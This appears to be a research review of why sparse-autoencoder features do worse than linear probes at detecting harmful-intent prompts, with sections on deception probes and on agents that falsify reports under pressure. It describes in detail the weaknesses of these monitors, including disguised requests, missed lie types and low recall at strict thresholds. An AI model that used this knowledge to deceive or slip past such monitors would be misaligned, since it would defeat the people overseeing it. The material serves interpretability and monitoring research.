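Out of distribution, the probe on the original vectors ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs. The loss of 0.048 raises that to about 49 in 1,000, or about 40 in 1,000 after fine-tuning.

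### Splitting, absorption or a missing feature

The single-feature result shows that this dictionary had no general "harmful intent" feature with good precision and recall, but it doesn't show why. The concept could have split into several features, a general feature could have lost cases to narrower ones, or the dictionary may never have learned a general feature.

The good fit with 5 to 20 features looks like splitting, but the researchers didn't count splits by how much each added feature raises F1 or follow the concept across dictionaries of different sizes. The features could also represent a mix of things that accompany harmful requests, such as violent vocabulary and the style of the disguises.

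Splitting could explain why few-feature probes did worse on new sources. Suppose that the harmful training prompts are about weapons, fraud and drugs, and that the dictionary has a feature for each. A probe on those three features classifies the training prompts perfectly. If a fifth of the harmful prompts in the new set are about stalking, the probe can't tell these from harmless prompts, and its AUROC falls to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A dense probe could do much better. With the strengths from the first splitting example (3 for the general harm direction and 2 for the kind of harm), the probe with the smallest weights that separates the training prompts would give a stalking prompt 87% of a weapons prompt's score, and a harmless prompt a score of 0.

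Absorption could make this worse. A general "harm" feature might no longer fire on weapons, fraud and drugs because narrower features had absorbed those cases, but still fire on stalking. One of the two methods the researchers used picks the features whose average activation differs most between harmful and harmless training prompts. The general feature would hardly fire on either set, so this method would leave out the one feature that could detect the new cases.

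Neither splitting nor absorption explains the loss in the reconstruction, since the narrow features still add the general direction to the reconstructed vector. The drop of 0.048 is therefore the study's best evidence that the dictionary itself lacks something. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information.

Using reconstructions hardly hurt the probe on familiar prompts, though, so the reconstructions of new prompts may still have contained the information in a direction that the probe had not learned to use. Training a probe on those reconstructions would settle this.

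Whatever the SAEs are missing, its rarity in the training text probably isn't the main cause. The researchers retrained SAEs from scratch on chat data, fine-tuned existing ones, and reset some features so that they could learn something new. They also added the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data. None of these variants was reliably better than the others, though the researchers warn that their setup may be too noisy to show small differences.

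### The researchers' explanations

Smith and colleagues give four possible reasons for the failure and guess that several apply at once:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts in the model. Even a perfect dictionary would then need many features to express it, and the linear probe would work by mixing a large number of concepts.
- It may be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, that the SAE has learned badly.
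- The dictionary may lack some of the directions that make up the concept.
- The dictionary may represent accidental differences between the two classes just as well as the real one, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real one.

If harmful intent isn't a basic concept, SAEs have a fundamental problem, because people want to detect it whether or not the model has a single direction for it. The labels may instead be vague, since what counts as harmful depends partly on the values of whoever writes the rules. The researchers doubt this explanation because a linear probe trained on one group's labels works well on datasets that other people built, which would be surprising if the labels were mostly arbitrary.

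There is more hope for SAEs if the cause is badly learned concepts or missing directions, because better training might fix either problem. The reconstruction result suggests that missing directions are at least part of the cause.

Accidental differences between the classes had less influence here because the researchers had already used the SAE to help remove some of them. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, and one of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to detect question marks. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences. These corrections also helped the linear probe, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs.

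*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the same point from other concepts. In one task, a probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on French ones. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, and it didn't fire at all on the French translation of the phrase. Removing features that another model had judged irrelevant raised the probe's score on the French sentences by only 0.024, and on new data in a logical entailment task by 0.052. The irrelevant features caused some of the failure, but most of it came from relevant features that were narrower than their labels.

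Disguising a harmful request could have a similar effect by changing which features fire. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied 27 SAEs on eight models and found that irrelevant context or a change of format shifted feature activations more than small edits to the wording did, even though the request stayed the same. In classifiers that use SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether a prompt is safe, the features that consistently shifted changed the scores more than ten times as much as other features with similar weights. They didn't run the same test on dense probes, so it isn't clear that features are more fragile than raw activations.

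### Whether this is a fair test of SAEs

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete or its features are clear, because even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the probe may use.

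Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, replied that he would have been content if SAEs had come close to the linear probe. He took a large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor. Marks's point weakens the inference from the sparse probes more than the inference from the reconstruction result, because a perfect dictionary would reconstruct the activations without loss.

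A reader raised the separate possibility that the model has its own concept, which agrees with the benchmark's "harmful intent" 98% of the time, and that the SAE found that concept instead. A feature for it would look like a slightly faulty harm detector even though it described the model correctly. The reader suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, instead of human labels. The same problem would arise for injustice, perhaps more often, since people disagree more about which cases count as unjust.

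### How much the linear probe detects

The claim that SAEs lose something assumes that the linear probe found harmful intent. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) partly supports this assumption. It reports probes with an AUROC above 0.9 for harmful intent, including on held-out data and in both early and late layers.

But a probe can score well by detecting how a prompt sounds. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models (models without chat training) using 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. On a separate benchmark, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Their AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's on prompts like those in training, but as little as 0.03 higher on the separate benchmark.

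The DeepMind probe had about nine times as many training examples, and its test set included misleading prompts of this kind, so it may well have learned more than wording. Comparing it with a text-only classifier on the same prompts would show how much of the 0.999 comes from wording.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents that deceive under pressure, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. The loss of 0.048 in the DeepMind study could therefore matter a great deal to anyone who monitors millions of mostly harmless conversations.

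### Misuse of biology and content moderation

SAEs did better in another comparison on a related concept. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognise prompts related to biological weapons. They describe the results as preliminary. On synthetic prompts, classifiers that used SAE features did about as well as classifiers that used raw activations, or slightly better, but on a "human" dataset they did worse.

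Their result for unfamiliar prompts contradicts DeepMind's. When they translated the synthetic prompts into other languages and encodings, the feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations.

Three differences could explain this. The Anthropic researchers trained their SAEs on extra biology text, so those dictionaries probably had more biology features. Their classifier could also use the whole dictionary, not just a few features. The shift differed too, since translating a request leaves its meaning explicit, while disguising it is meant to hide that meaning.

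The comparison may also have favored the SAE features. The features did best when the classifier used each one's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and the researchers pooled the raw activations in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this pooling puts raw activations at a disadvantage, because a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. On 60 of their own datasets, pooled SAE features beat a probe on the last token 19.6% of the time. When they added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to to the comparison, the share fell to 8.7%. Smith and colleagues, however, found that pooling made little difference for harmful intent, probably because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the marker that closes the user's turn.

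Bricken and colleagues also trained classifiers on the SAE's reconstruction error. Where the features did worse than raw activations, adding the error closed the gap. A classifier that used only the error did about as well as one that used the features or the raw activations. So the error contained information about misuse, but most of that information was probably in the features too. They suggest that the L1 penalty makes each feature fire too weakly, which leaves some of its direction in the error. If so, finding a moral distinction in the error doesn't show that the dictionary has no feature for it.

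In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on GPT-4o and used it to detect harassment and violence in passages labelled by experts. Probes on the SAE features outperformed probes on raw activations, although the SAE's training text wasn't chosen for these tasks. Each SAE probe used about 1,000 features, so the result doesn't show that the dictionary has a feature for harassment. The raw-activation probes used either the last token or the highest value of each coordinate across tokens, so the comparison is open to the objection about weak baselines.

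Together with the DeepMind study, this suggests that an SAE's information about harm is spread over many features. A classifier that can use hundreds of them may lose little of that information, but a person who reads a single feature as "harassment" gets much less of it.

### Deception

According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried using SAE features in 2025 to detect deceptive behaviour and found that linear probes did better, as they did for harmful intent.

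Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found hardly any difference. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration and tested them on other kinds of lie. They used layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 131,000 features. The table shows AUROC for a simple linear classifier. The last two columns give an approximate ceiling, from probes trained on half of each test set. These probes read the activations after the researchers asked the model whether it had just deceived the user.

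| Kind of lie in the test | Activations | SAE features | Ceiling, activations | Ceiling, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| A wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

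The SAE features did about as well as the activations because both did poorly. In the last row, the probes ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies more than half the time. The ceilings show that the activations contained information about each kind of lie and that the dictionary kept most of it, but what the probes learned from one kind of lie did not apply to another.

This gives some support to the idea that a model may represent in several ways what people regard as a single concept. *Telling FIBS* (2026), on detecting sabotage and deception, cites other work suggesting that models represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions. If so, a dictionary without a general "deception" feature may accurately reflect the model. Harmful intent looks different, since one direction worked across several datasets, so the lack of a good feature for it is more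 plausibly a failure of the SAE.

### Larger and newer dictionaries

The DeepMind researchers didn't report how their results changed with dictionary size. The best evidence on size comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to morality. They used the same layer of Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. Size made little difference, but dictionaries with a higher L0 did better, and so did probes that used more features.

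Their main test simulated a practitioner who chooses the method with the best validation score. Including SAE probes among the methods slightly lowered the average test score, even with plenty of training data. SAEs didn't help when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. Smith and colleagues note that SAE probes did better on the simpler tasks in this collection, where a single feature closely matched the concept, than on subtle ones. Most moral concepts are probably more like the subtle tasks.

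Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used the same layer to detect spam. A dictionary of 262,000 features did worse than one of 16,000, but it was also sparser (L0 of 259 versus 408), so its size may not be the reason.

New SAE designs haven't helped much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found a slight improvement over time that wasn't statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces another design that beats older SAEs on the probing test in SAEBench but does only slightly better on the 113 tasks.

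Nobody seems to have repeated the harmful-intent test on a newer or larger dictionary. The closest recent result is about a different safety concept, whether a model can tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that a linear probe could predict this in Gemma 3 1B, but no SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction.

Repeating the experiment would take fairly little work, because Gemma Scope already has dictionaries of several sizes for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Researchers could leave one kind of harm out of the probe's training each time and record how well the best single feature, the best 20 features and the reconstruction detect that harm at each dictionary size. If the best single feature got worse as the dictionary grew while the reconstruction got better, splitting or absorption would be the likely cause.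 If the reconstruction stayed equally poor at every size, the problem would more likely be something that SAEs of this kind don't learn.
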